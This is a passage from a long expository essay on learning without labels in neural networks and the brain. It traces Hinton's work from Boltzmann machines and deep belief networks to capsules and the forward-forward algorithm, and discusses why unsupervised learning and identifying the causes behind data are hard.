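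Better label-free methods changed the result. In *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet without its labels and compared them with neural recordings from macaques. The best networks used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent altered versions of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently. They predicted neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best label-trained networks did, and their layers matched the visual areas in order, from early to late. Older label-free methods, such as autoencoders, did worse. Networks trained contrastively on video from cameras worn by small children also matched the recordings well.

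Labels still helped in one respect. When Zhuang and colleagues added a small number of them, the networks' mistakes became noticeably more like people's. Labels may therefore have more to do with how people sort what they see than with how the visual cortex represents it.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, obtained a similar result for people. Their network learned to bring five altered versions of each photograph close to their average and to push them away from other photographs it had seen recently. It learned to tell individual pictures apart without category labels, but pictures of the same kind of object still ended up near one another. When Konkle and Alvarez compared the network with brain scans using the similarity method, it matched the human ventral stream about as well as networks trained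 on category labels.

Later comparisons suggest that a model's training objective matters less to how well it matches the brain than the pictures it is trained on. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 models with human brain scans. When other factors were equal, models with quite different designs and objectives matched the scans almost equally well, while changing the training images had the largest and most consistent effect. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a label-free network, that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. The largest version, given the most training on the kind of photographs people take in everyday life, matched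 the brain most closely.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 models and found that larger ones kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match to neurons levelled off. Conwell and colleagues found that many of their models predicted the brain equally well despite having clearly different representations, possibly because the usual ways of fitting models to brains are too flexible to tell them apart. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that a model can predict neurons well by using features that merely occur together with the ones the brain uses, and that only controlled experiments can separate the two.

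These matches show that a network can develop representations like those of the visual cortex without labels, which the 2014 results had put in doubt. They cannot show that the cortex learned this way, since networks trained with labels match it about equally well. The reason to think it did is that infants have very few labels to learn from.

### Could the cortex compute something like backpropagation?

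All of these networks learned by backpropagation, with or without labels. Hinton has gone back and forth on whether the brain does the same. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* reports that in the 2014 Reddit session he saw "a small chance that the cortex really is doing backpropagation". According to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*, the success of large networks later made him think it "far more plausible" that the brain changes its synapses to follow the gradient of some objective. In 2022 he told Hanson that the brain probably does not use backpropagation, though he still thought it could. If evolution can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth, he said, it can surely turn one into something that does backpropagation.

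There are specific obstacles to the brain learning by backpropagation. In an artificial network, errors travel backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards, but a synapse carries signals only one way. Errors can also be positive or negative, while a neuron cannot fire a negative number of times. In standard backpropagation, the backward pass leaves the units' activity unchanged, whereas feedback in the brain changes how neurons fire.

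In the review *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, including Hinton, use this last fact to propose that feedback nudges the activity of neurons towards values that would have given a better result. The difference between a neuron's activity before and after the nudge then serves as its error, and each synapse can change using only the signals available to it locally. Lillicrap and others had shown in 2016 that some networks can learn even when errors return through fixed random weights, so the feedback connections may not need to mirror the forward ones exactly.

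Hinton explained to Synced how this would deal with negative errors. If the error is the rate at which a neuron's activity changes, it can be positive or negative, since activity can rise or fall. The synapse would then change in proportion to the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the rate of change of the receiving neuron's activity. He and James McClelland had suggested using such changes in activity in the 1980s.

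He nevertheless had two doubts. The first was that the brain has many connections but little experience, a mismatch he also described to Mounk. This led him to call backpropagation "too good an algorithm for the brain". The second concerned events that unfold over time. Networks that learn from video by the standard method have to store a sequence and work backwards through it. Hinton told Hanson that the brain cannot do this while also processing new images.

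Hinton's own alternative at the time, back relaxation, compared what a higher layer predicted about the parts of an object with what a lower layer extracted from the image. Information about errors moved back only one layer each time the network saw the image. Hinton was excited by it until he ran better controls. He then found that training one layer at a time from the bottom up, as he had done in 2006, worked just as well, which he called "a huge disappointment".

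The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly is more confident. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he argues that the cortex does approximate backpropagation, and that its errors are differences in activity over time. In his theory, the cortex first predicts what it is about to sense. About a tenth of a second later, a burst of signals through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, conveys what was actually sensed. The change from the first state to the second spreads through connections that run in both directions, and gives each neuron an approximation of the error that backpropagation would have computed. The correct answer is whatever the senses detect next, so this kind of learning would need no labels.

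O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) on pairs of connected neurons kept alive outside the brain. The researchers made both neurons fire at one rate for a tenth of a second, then at the same or a different rate for another tenth, and repeated this ten times. When the rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes a second, the synapse became stronger, and when it fell from 50 to 25, the synapse became weaker. A steady rate of either 25 or 50 produced no lasting change. This is hard to reconcile with the traditional view that synapses strengthen when neurons are highly active together, because the neurons were most active at the steady rate of 50.

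The experiment supports the part of the theory about a single synapse. It does not test whether useful errors can travel through several areas of a living cortex, as they would have to for the brain to learn the way deep networks do.

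## How did Hinton's own label-free methods work, and why did labelled training overtake them?

### The Boltzmann machine

The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton preferred to backpropagation in the early 1980s, learns to produce data like the data it receives. Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski found its learning rule in 1983. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) tested the rule on small problems.

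Every unit is either on or off, and every connection works equally in both directions. The visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white picture. The other units are hidden, and their states form an interpretation of the picture. In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) used the example of a line drawing of a solid object. Many different edges in three-dimensional space could produce the same line on paper. If each hidden unit stands for one possible edge, units for edges that could produce the same line should have negative weights between them, and units for edges that meet at right angles should have positive ones. With good weights, the network would settle on a sensible solid shape.

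The network's energy measures how badly a whole set of states fits together:

E = − Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Only pairs with both units on contribute. If three units are on and the weights between them are 3, 3 and −1, the energy is −5.

A unit that receives a positive total input lowers the energy by turning on. If units always did this, the network would slide into the nearest dip in energy and stay there, even if a much better interpretation lay elsewhere. Units in a Boltzmann machine therefore choose with some randomness. A unit whose total input is x turns on with probability

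p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. After enough of these choices the network reaches thermal equilibrium. Individual units keep switching, but the share of time that the network spends in each overall state no longer changes. At a temperature of 1, that share is proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy states are the most common.

Learning compares two situations. In the first, a training picture fixes the visible units while the hidden ones settle. In the second, all the units run freely, which Hinton calls dreaming. The rule for each weight is

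Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is how often the two units are on together with data present, p′ᵢⱼ is how often they are on together when the network runs freely, and ε is the learning rate. Suppose two units are on together 80 percent of the time with data and 50 percent of the time without, and the learning rate is 0.1. The change is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.03. This lowers the energy of every state in which both units are on by 0.03, which makes each of those states about 3 percent more likely relative to the rest. The two units will then be on together slightly more often in the next free run. The weight stops changing, on average, when the two frequencies match.

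The rule needs no labels or backward pass. A weight changes according to the behaviour of the two units it joins, yet Ackley and colleagues proved that the change reduces the mismatch between the network's own distribution of pictures and the real one. This made the rule attractive as a theory of the brain. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, Hinton and Sejnowski were "completely convinced it must be how the brain works" and expected a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine, though Hinton's 2024 prize was for physics.

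A Boltzmann machine trained on handwritten 2s can also produce a new one, which a classifier cannot do. Sejnowski (2026), in *The Power of Learning*, contrasts the machine with a network that learns from labelled digits to recognize whether a picture shows a 2.

### Why sampling made it slow

Ackley and colleagues called their algorithm "very slow". In their smallest test, two groups of four visible units were connected to each other only through two hidden units. Each training pattern turned on one unit in the first group and its partner in the second, so the network had to learn a two-digit binary code for four items. It succeeded in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 learning cycles. But the network had to settle 16 times in each cycle, half of them with data and half without, so a typical run took about 1,760 settlings.

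With eight items and three hidden units, the median rose to 1,570 cycles, and in four of the 20 runs the network had found only seven of the eight codewords after 4,000 cycles. It did better when it had more hidden units than it needed. With 40 items and ten hidden units, almost twice the minimum, it eventually completed 98.6 percent of the patterns correctly.

Settling also takes longer as learning makes the weights grow. Even after the network settles, its estimates of the two frequencies are noisy. If the true values are 0.51 and 0.50, estimating each from 100 independent samples gives a typical error of 0.05, five times the difference the rule depends on.

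The noise can also push the weights in the wrong direction. In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) compared the weights to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which collects where the sheet is still even though nothing on average pushes it there. Similarly, the weights drift towards values that make the samples less variable, whether or not those values fit the data.

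### Wake-sleep

In 1995 Hinton and three co-authors avoided the long settling by giving the network two sets of connections. Recognition connections run up from the picture to the hidden layers, and generative connections run back down to the picture.

In the wake phase, the recognition connections turn a real picture into hidden states, and training adjusts the generative connections to reconstruct each layer from the one above. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce an invented picture from the top down. Because the network has a record of the hidden states that produced this picture, training can adjust the recognition connections to recover them. Each set of connections produces the training targets for the other, so nobody has to label the pictures.

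Hinton and his colleagues trained a separate network on each of the ten digits, then assigned each new image to the digit whose network could describe it most compactly. This method had an error rate of 4.8 percent, against 5.6 percent for a network trained by backpropagation on the same small images.

Wake-sleep has a weakness when two causes compete to explain the same thing. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gives the example of a house that suddenly jumps. Either a truck hit it or there was an earthquake, but almost certainly not both. The recognition connections set each hidden unit in a layer independently, so sleep training would lead them to give each cause an even chance. They would then select both causes a quarter of the time and neither cause another quarter. The sleep phase also trains them on pictures the network generates, which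 look little like real ones early in training.

### The restricted machine and its shortcut

The version of the Boltzmann machine that became practical was a simpler one that Paul Smolensky introduced in 1986. It has one visible layer and one hidden layer, with connections between the layers but none within them. Once a picture fixes the visible units, the hidden units don't affect one another, so they can all reach equilibrium in a single simultaneous update.

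The free-running phase still needed many rounds of updates. Hinton replaced it with a shortcut called contrastive divergence:

1. Put a training picture on the visible units.
2. Update all the hidden units together.
3. Update all the visible units from the hidden ones, which gives a reconstruction of the picture.
4. Update the hidden units once more and stop.

Each weight then changes in proportion to how often the two units it connects are both on for the picture, minus how often they are both on for the reconstruction. Any difference between the reconstruction and the original shows how the model tends to distort real data, and the update reduces that tendency. Because a reconstruction resembles the picture it came from, the subtraction also cancels most of the random variation.

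The shortcut does not follow the exact gradient of the quantity it is meant to reduce, because Hinton left out one term that was hard to compute. Simulations had shown that this term was small and seldom opposed the others. Because the reconstructions stay close to the data, the method could also fail to correct a model that gave high probability to pictures far from anything in the training set. Hinton thought this unlikely if the probabilities varied smoothly, and suggested occasionally letting the model run freely for a long time to find such pictures.

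Hinton reports that Netflix combined restricted Boltzmann machines with other methods to predict which films its users would like. But these machines have only one hidden layer, which is not enough for recognising objects or speech, because those tasks require features built from simpler features.

### The deep belief network of 2006

Hinton and colleagues solved this by stacking the machines. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on images of handwritten digits, froze its weights, and used the states of its hidden units as the data for a second machine. They repeated the process for a third and called the result a deep belief network. They described the procedure as greedy because each layer learns without regard to later ones.

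They also proved that adding layers in this way can improve the model. Let v be a picture and h a pattern of states in the first hidden layer. For any method Q of guessing h from v,

log p(v) ≥ Σ Q(h|v) [log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

where both sums run over all possible patterns h. The left side is the log of the probability that the model gives to the picture, which training should raise. On the right, p(v|h) is the probability of the picture given the hidden pattern, and p(h) is the probability of the hidden pattern itself.

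The proof begins with a model in which the layers above the first reuse its weights. Q is then exactly right, so the two sides are equal, say at −100. The researchers freeze the first layer, which fixes Q and p(v|h), and train the next layer to give higher probability to the hidden patterns that real pictures produce. Only p(h) changes, so the right side rises, perhaps to −95. The left side can never be smaller than the right, so it must also be at least −95. The guarantee is weaker for later layers, because the right side keeps rising but the probability itself may fall.

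The guarantee gave a reason to try stacking, but it did not cover the network they trained. It requires slow, exact learning in each layer, but they used contrastive divergence, which they acknowledged "voids the guarantee". The simplest form of the argument also assumes layers of equal size, while theirs had 500, 500 and 2,000 units. And a model that gives higher probability to pictures of digits is not necessarily better at telling a 3 from an 8, so only the experiment could show whether stacking worked.

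They used the MNIST digits and gave the network no information about which pixels were neighbours. Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer and left an error rate of 2.49 percent. They then adjusted all the layers together with a version of wake-sleep and eventually added the training images that they had held back. The whole process took about a week and reduced the error to 1.25 percent. The paper compared this with published results for other methods:

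| Method | Uses the layout of the pixels? | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | No | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | No | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | No | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | No | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour, all 60,000 examples | No | 2.8% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | Yes | 0.95% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network with distorted copies of the digits | Yes | 0.4% |

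A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between classes, and nearest neighbour gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the image.

The deep belief network led narrowly on a test of 10,000 digits, making 15 fewer mistakes than the support vector machine and 26 fewer than the best ordinary network in the comparison. When the researchers left the finished network running for six more weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12 and 1.31 percent. Networks that learned from labels by backpropagation already did much better if their designers could use the layout of the pixels and add distorted copies of the training images. Hinton and colleagues saw no obvious reason why a generative model could not use the layout too, and said they were working on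 it.

The deep belief network also used labels. Its top layer received the correct digit alongside the image features and learned to model the two together. To classify a new image, the researchers tried each of the ten labels and chose the one that fitted best. But the lower layers had learned their first features without labels, and the network could also generate images of any digit. In unfinished work, the researchers were replacing the labels with recordings of people speaking the digits, which is close to Hinton's description of a child hearing the word "cow" while looking at a cow.

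### Success in speech

Researchers soon found a simpler way to use the stack, which was to add an output layer for the labels and train the whole network by backpropagation, starting from the weights that the Boltzmann machines had learned. In his Nobel lecture, as transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that this network learned much faster than one starting from random weights, because it already had sensible features. He said it also performed much better on new examples, because most of what it had learned came from patterns in the data.

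The method's first major practical success was in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed applied it to TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences used to test how well a system identifies individual speech sounds. Their best network had an error rate of 23.0 percent, lower than those of the methods they compared it with. In *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reduced the error rate to 20.5 percent by adding a more elaborate first layer. This was lower than any previously published result for speakers who were not in the training data.

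The older systems used Gaussian mixture models, which describe each sound as a blend of bell-shaped distributions. The overview *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* reports that deep networks beat them on a variety of tests, sometimes by a large margin. Pretraining contributed to this improvement. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2* report that it always lowered the error rate on TIMIT.

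The speech networks still needed labels for the second stage of training, though pretraining helped them make better use of those labels. According to the slides, an older recogniser first assigned each short stretch of sound one of 183 labels, which stood for the three parts of each of 61 speech sounds. The network then learned to output these labels.

Hinton's students took the method to the leading speech groups, and in 2012 Google began using a system based on stacked Boltzmann machines on Android phones. That autumn, another of Hinton's projects showed that a deep network could work without stacked Boltzmann machines.

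### The ImageNet result of 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with convolutional networks trained by backpropagation on labelled photographs. Each system had five guesses per photograph. Their entry got all five wrong on 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

The entry combined seven networks. Two had been pretrained, using labels, on a larger release of ImageNet. The other five started from random weights and learned only from the competition's labelled photographs. Together they had an error rate of 16.4 percent, so the pretraining accounted for little of the lead.

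Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they had left out label-free pretraining to simplify their experiments, and that they expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labels. Their network beat every rival by a wide margin without it, but because they did not test pretraining, their result does not show that it would have been useless on ImageNet.

### Why pretraining stopped being necessary

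Pretraining had solved two problems, and by 2012 there were other solutions to both. The first was getting a deep network to learn at all. As the error passes down through the layers, backpropagation multiplies it by the slope of each unit's response. The units in the 2006 networks had an S-shaped response whose slope is never more than a quarter, so the slopes in eight layers shrink the error by a factor of at least 65,000, though large weights can make up for this. Starting weights from a Boltzmann machine helped by giving the lower layers useful features before backpropagation began.

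The 2012 networks used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Their slope is 1 when active, so they do not shrink the error as it passes back through the network. In a test on small photographs, Krizhevsky and his co-authors found that a network of these units reached the same training error about six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Researchers also found simpler ways to choose starting weights, mainly by scaling the random values to the number of connections.

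The second problem was overfitting when labels were scarce. A network that has learned its features from unlabelled pictures needs labels only to adjust them, but this advantage matters less with 1.28 million labelled photographs than with a few thousand. Training on altered copies of the photographs and using dropout, which randomly switches off units, removed much of the remaining overfitting.

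Faster computers made it possible to use all this data. The 2006 network had about 1.7 million weights and took a week to train on an ordinary processor. Each of the 2012 networks had about 60 million weights and took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

Hinton compares the stacked Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, because they helped researchers make the transition to deep learning, which many had thought impossible, and were no longer needed afterwards. This seems fair as history, since the success of pretraining persuaded people to work on deep networks. But Hinton had once expected the machines to play a much larger role. In 2006 he and his co-authors argued that generative models could learn many more parameters than label-trained ones without overfitting, because a picture contains far more information than its label. In 2012 his own group used labels alone to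 train a network 35 times larger than the 2006 deep belief network.

This counted against the claim that machines would do better to learn without labels. If features learned from labels had been inherently worse, adding more labels should not have removed the advantage of pretraining. Hinton later attributed the earlier failures mainly to scale. The result did not weaken the claim about brains, because no child receives a million labelled photographs. Nor did it show what would happen when networks became too large for the available labels. That later happened in language, and label-free pretraining returned, a sequence Hinton described to Synced as "on again, off again".

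### Capsules

After 2012 Hinton kept looking for alternatives to the convolutional networks that had made his group famous. He objected that they do not represent how the parts of an object fit together. He proposed arranging units in groups called capsules, each representing a part or a whole object and its pose (position, size and orientation).

A capsule that detects a possible eye can predict where the face should be, and so can one that detects a possible nose. If the predictions agree, there is probably a face. Hinton told Synced that this is difficult because a circle might be a left eye, a right eye, a car wheel or a doorknob. It has to vote for every object it could belong to, so most of its votes are wrong. In 2017 his group dealt with this by repeatedly shifting each part's votes towards the objects on which they agreed with the votes of other parts. The group trained those capsules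 with labels because it thought that would be the easy way to get them working.

The 2019 version, the stacked capsule autoencoder, learns without labels and resolves the ambiguity earlier. Before voting, the parts exchange information through a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Hinton compared this to the word "may", which could be a month or a verb until "June" appears nearby. Similarly, a circle is more likely to be an eye if there is a triangle where the nose should be. Each part then casts fewer, more specific votes. Training rewards the network for finding whole objects from which it can predict the parts. For example, if it represents a small face tilted at 45 degrees in one corner, it should be able to predict a still smaller nose at the same angle.

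Kosiorek, Sabour, Hinton and colleagues tested the method in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019) by grouping images according to which object capsules were active, then using labels only to name the groups. Accuracy was 98.7 percent on MNIST's handwritten digits, 55 percent on photographs of house numbers and about 25 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10 percent. The method built its parts from a limited set of learned templates, which suits pen strokes much better than photographs of frogs and lorries.

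The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* includes two label-free successors, Flow Capsules and Canonical Capsules. The first used motion to find the parts of an object, and the second worked with three-dimensional shapes. But on ordinary photographs, capsules fell behind a different label-free approach that Hinton also worked on. This approach grew out of his work with Sue Becker in the early 1990s. Other researchers revived it in 2018, and by 2020 an improved version, SimCLR, was competitive with labelled training on ImageNet.

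### Back relaxation

Hinton also kept looking for a learning rule that would suit the brain better than backpropagation. One candidate, back relaxation, trained each layer to agree with a prediction from the layer above. The higher layer could draw on more of the picture, so its prediction might identify an ambiguous circle as an eye. To prevent the layers from agreeing by producing the same output for every picture, the method also required the features from one picture to disagree with the predictions from another.

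Back relaxation seemed promising because a layer only needed to compare two signals it already had. But Hinton told Synced that he "hadn't done the controls carefully enough" at first, and he later found that it did no better than the greedy training of 2006. That was a serious problem because the one thing back relaxation added was predictions from above, which greedy training doesn't use. He still hoped to make it work better, because otherwise, he said, it was "not worth doing".

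### The forward-forward algorithm

His next attempt returned to the Boltzmann machine's idea of strengthening the network's response to real data and weakening its response to invented data. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton (2022) replaced the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, one on real (positive) data and the other on negative data that look similar but are wrong in some important way.

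Each layer has its own objective. Its goodness is the sum of the squares of its units' outputs, and training tries to make this high for positive data and low for negative data. The probability that an input is real is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − θ)))

where g is the goodness and θ is a threshold. If three units output 1, 2 and 0, the goodness is 5. With a threshold of 3, the layer gives the input a probability of about 0.88 of being real. The weights change to raise this number for real data and lower it for negative data, without any error from the layers above.

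Each layer rescales its outputs to a standard total length before passing them on, so the next layer receives only the pattern of relative activity. Otherwise the next layer could distinguish real data from negative data by the strength of the outputs alone, without learning new features.

To learn without labels, Hinton made negative images by joining large patches of one handwritten digit to patches of another. Up close the strokes look normal, but the overall shape is wrong, so the network has to learn about shapes. A simple classifier trained with labels on the features the network learned had an error rate of 1.37 percent on MNIST, or 1.16 percent when each unit saw only a local region of the picture. These results are about as good as those of the 2006 deep belief network.

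The algorithm can also use labels. Hinton wrote the label into the edge of the image, so that a picture with the correct label was positive data and the same picture with a wrong label was negative data. This version had an error rate of 1.36 percent but took 60 passes through the training images, while backpropagation needed about 20 for a similar result. On CIFAR-10 its test error was at least 41 percent, compared with 37 to 39 percent for backpropagation in networks of the same design. Hinton concluded that his method was unlikely to replace backpropagation where electrical power was plentiful. He thought it might be useful as a model of the cortex and for very low-power hardware, because it does not require an exact description of what each unit computes.

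In an early draft, Hinton reported that a network could learn from real data for a long stretch and then from data it generated itself for another, much like waking and sleeping. This would have made the algorithm more like the brain, but he later wrote that he could not reproduce the result and suspected a bug. In his 2024 Nobel lecture, he said he was still optimistic that the brain uses sleep for unlearning.

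Other researchers have improved the forward-forward algorithm considerably. Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Channel-Wise Competitive Learning for the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, adapted it to convolutional networks trained with labels and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 78.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, accuracy was 51.2 percent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, used labels only to train the final classifier. They made positive examples by pairing an image with itself and negative ones by pairing it with a different image, and reached 80.8 percent on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks trained with labels and backpropagation had passed 95 percent on CIFAR-10 years before Hinton proposed the algorithm.

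## Why is learning without labels hard?

Ilya Sutskever, who won the 2012 ImageNet competition with Krizhevsky and Hinton, still found unsupervised learning "mysterious" three years later. "How do you even think about unsupervised learning?" he asked in an interview published as *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015). He could not say what he wanted from it, beyond wanting the model "to understand, whatever that means", and he knew of no important application in which it made a profound difference.

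Supervised learning did not puzzle him in this way. In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he said that three lines of mathematics explain why it works. Suppose training can choose among N functions and uses n labelled examples. The probability that even one of those functions does worse on new examples than on the training examples by more than ε is at most

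N e^(−2nε²)

A model that takes a million bits to write down is one of 2^1,000,000 possible functions. If it is trained on 100 million labelled examples, there is practically no chance of a gap above six percentage points between its error on those examples and its error on new ones, as long as both come from the same source. The formula behind this guarantee does not explain every success with labels. Hinton's digit network had about 8,000 weights for each training image, far too many for the formula to give any guarantee. But it does connect the error that training reduces to the error on new examples, which is what people want to be low.

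Unsupervised learning has no such connection. Training might reduce a network's error in reconstructing photographs when the researcher wants it to recognise cats. By 2023 Sutskever thought unsupervised learning worked in practice, as researchers had long hoped, but he still found it strange that "you optimize one objective but you care about another objective".

### Most of an image has little to do with its class

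A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, and each value takes eight bits:

224 × 224 × 3 × 8 ≈ 1.2 million bits

Specifying a picture's ImageNet class takes about ten bits. A generative model is scored on the probability it gives to the whole picture, so it can improve a great deal without learning anything about classes. If slightly better predictions of fur and grass save a thousandth of a bit on each of the picture's 150,528 colour values, the model gains about 150 bits per picture. Giving a perfect model the class would save at most ten bits.

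That comparison somewhat understates the value of knowing about objects. The name "cat" carries few bits, but a model that has learned what cats look like can predict the second ear from the first, which may improve its guesses about thousands of pixels. A model that keeps improving should therefore learn about objects eventually, but learning without labels is still hard because the model may learn a great many other things first.

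In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested which patterns in a picture are most useful for classifying it, using Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They separated patterns that account for much of the variation between pixels, such as broad areas of light and colour, from patterns that account for little, such as fine detail. A classifier trained with labels on only the strongest patterns, which explained 90 percent of the variation, reached 45 percent accuracy. One trained the same way on only the weakest patterns, which explained 20 percent, reached 55 percent.

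An autoencoder that minimises squared error learns these patterns in the wrong order for recognition. It learns the strongest patterns first, because they reduce the error most, and the weak ones exponentially more slowly. This would explain why its features keep getting more useful long after the reconstructions look good.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. One network in each pair only learned to reconstruct the pictures, and the other also learned from labels. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test pictures, while their recognition accuracy ranged from 50 percent to almost 90 percent. The first network could therefore have had the better representation with the same reconstruction error, but reducing that error did not lead to it.

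The mismatch was small for pictures without backgrounds and grew with busier scenes, more specific classes and higher resolution. This fits the results of Hinton's methods, which did well on handwritten digits and poorly on ordinary photographs.

The best reply is to change the task, for example by masking part of a picture and training the network to fill it in. Copying broad areas of colour then helps the network less. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised the ImageNet accuracy of one kind of autoencoder from about 50 percent to 74 percent. But they also proved that, for linear networks, adding Gaussian noise to the pictures and training the network to remove it does not change how useful the features are. Masking also needs tuning. The best patch size differed between datasets, and on a set of Arabic digits most kinds of masking made the features worse. Somebody has to choose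 the task, and it is hard to choose well without knowing what the features will be used for.

### Different causes can produce the same data

A more ambitious aim is to recover the causes of the data, as Hinton hoped the Boltzmann machine would do when it inferred three-dimensional edges from a line drawing. This is hard because two different sets of causes can produce exactly the same pictures, a problem that more data or computing power would not solve.

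Suppose a program draws discs. Their size z₁ and brightness z₂, measured from the average, are independent standard Gaussian variables, which means that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0), so it stays the same when the axes rotate. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

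u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Suppose the discs in a set of pictures vary in size and brightness, and that these are independent standard Gaussians. One model can describe each disc by its size and its brightness. Another can use one number for how large and bright the disc is and a second for how large and dark it is, and these are also independent standard Gaussians. Both models give every picture the same probability, so no number of extra pictures would help a learner choose between them.

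Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call this an old problem in statistics and explain that it can be solved if the causes are not Gaussian and combine linearly. If size and brightness were spread evenly between two limits, the pairs would fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, they would fill a diamond, in which a high value of u₁ leaves little room for u₂ to vary. The new variables would depend on each other, so a method that looks for independent causes, such as independent component analysis (ICA), could rule them out.

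Assuming that the causes are independent is not enough when they can combine in any way, as they may in a photograph. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, full version 1999) that there are then always infinitely many solutions. A solution is easy to construct for people's height and weight, for example. One can keep height and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. One can also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs are independent, so independence alone cannot determine which pair is the real one.

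In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result about disentangled representations, in which each number stands for one cause. For any set of two or more independent causes, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. The pictures alone therefore cannot determine whether a method has found the causes or a complete mixture of them.

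They also tested whether methods in use at the time avoided this problem in practice. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six settings for each method and 50 random starts for each setting. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the networks separated the causes. Method and setting together explained 59 percent, and the random start accounted for the rest. Better separation also did not reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer labels.

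These theorems apply to learners that assume nothing about the world, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable method can use. The theorems also matter less for recognition than for finding causes. A linear classifier works as well on u₁ and u₂ as on size and brightness, because it can undo the rotation with its own weights. More complicated mixtures are still a problem, because one layer cannot undo them.

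Changes over time can show which causes are real. Suppose the discs appear in a film, where size has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and brightness a correlation of 0.5, and neither affects the other. After the rotation, u₁ in one frame has a correlation of 0.2 with u₂ in the next, so a learner that looks for causes that change independently of each other can reject the rotated pair. If size and brightness changed at the same rate, the correlation between u₁ and the next frame's u₂ would be zero, and the learner could not tell the two pairs apart. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes two methods that use different kinds of structure in time and provably recover the causes even when they combine nonlinearly.

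Pairs of pictures can help in a similar way. If two photographs show the same cup in different light, the differences between them cannot come from the cup's shape. *SplitJEPA* (2026) proves that a network can use such pairs to separate the group of causes that stay the same from the group that changes, provided there is enough variation. Actions provide further evidence, because dimming a lamp changes its brightness but not its size. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives conditions under which a network that predicts the results of actions can identify the hidden causes.

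A child who watches a cup move and then pushes it gets evidence that a folder of unrelated photographs lacks, and nobody has to supply an answer. The impossibility results are therefore a stronger objection to learning from isolated pictures than to the kind of learning Hinton attributes to children.

### When the inputs say nothing about the labels

Even a perfect model of the inputs may not help to predict the labels. The probability of an input x together with its label y has two factors:

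P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

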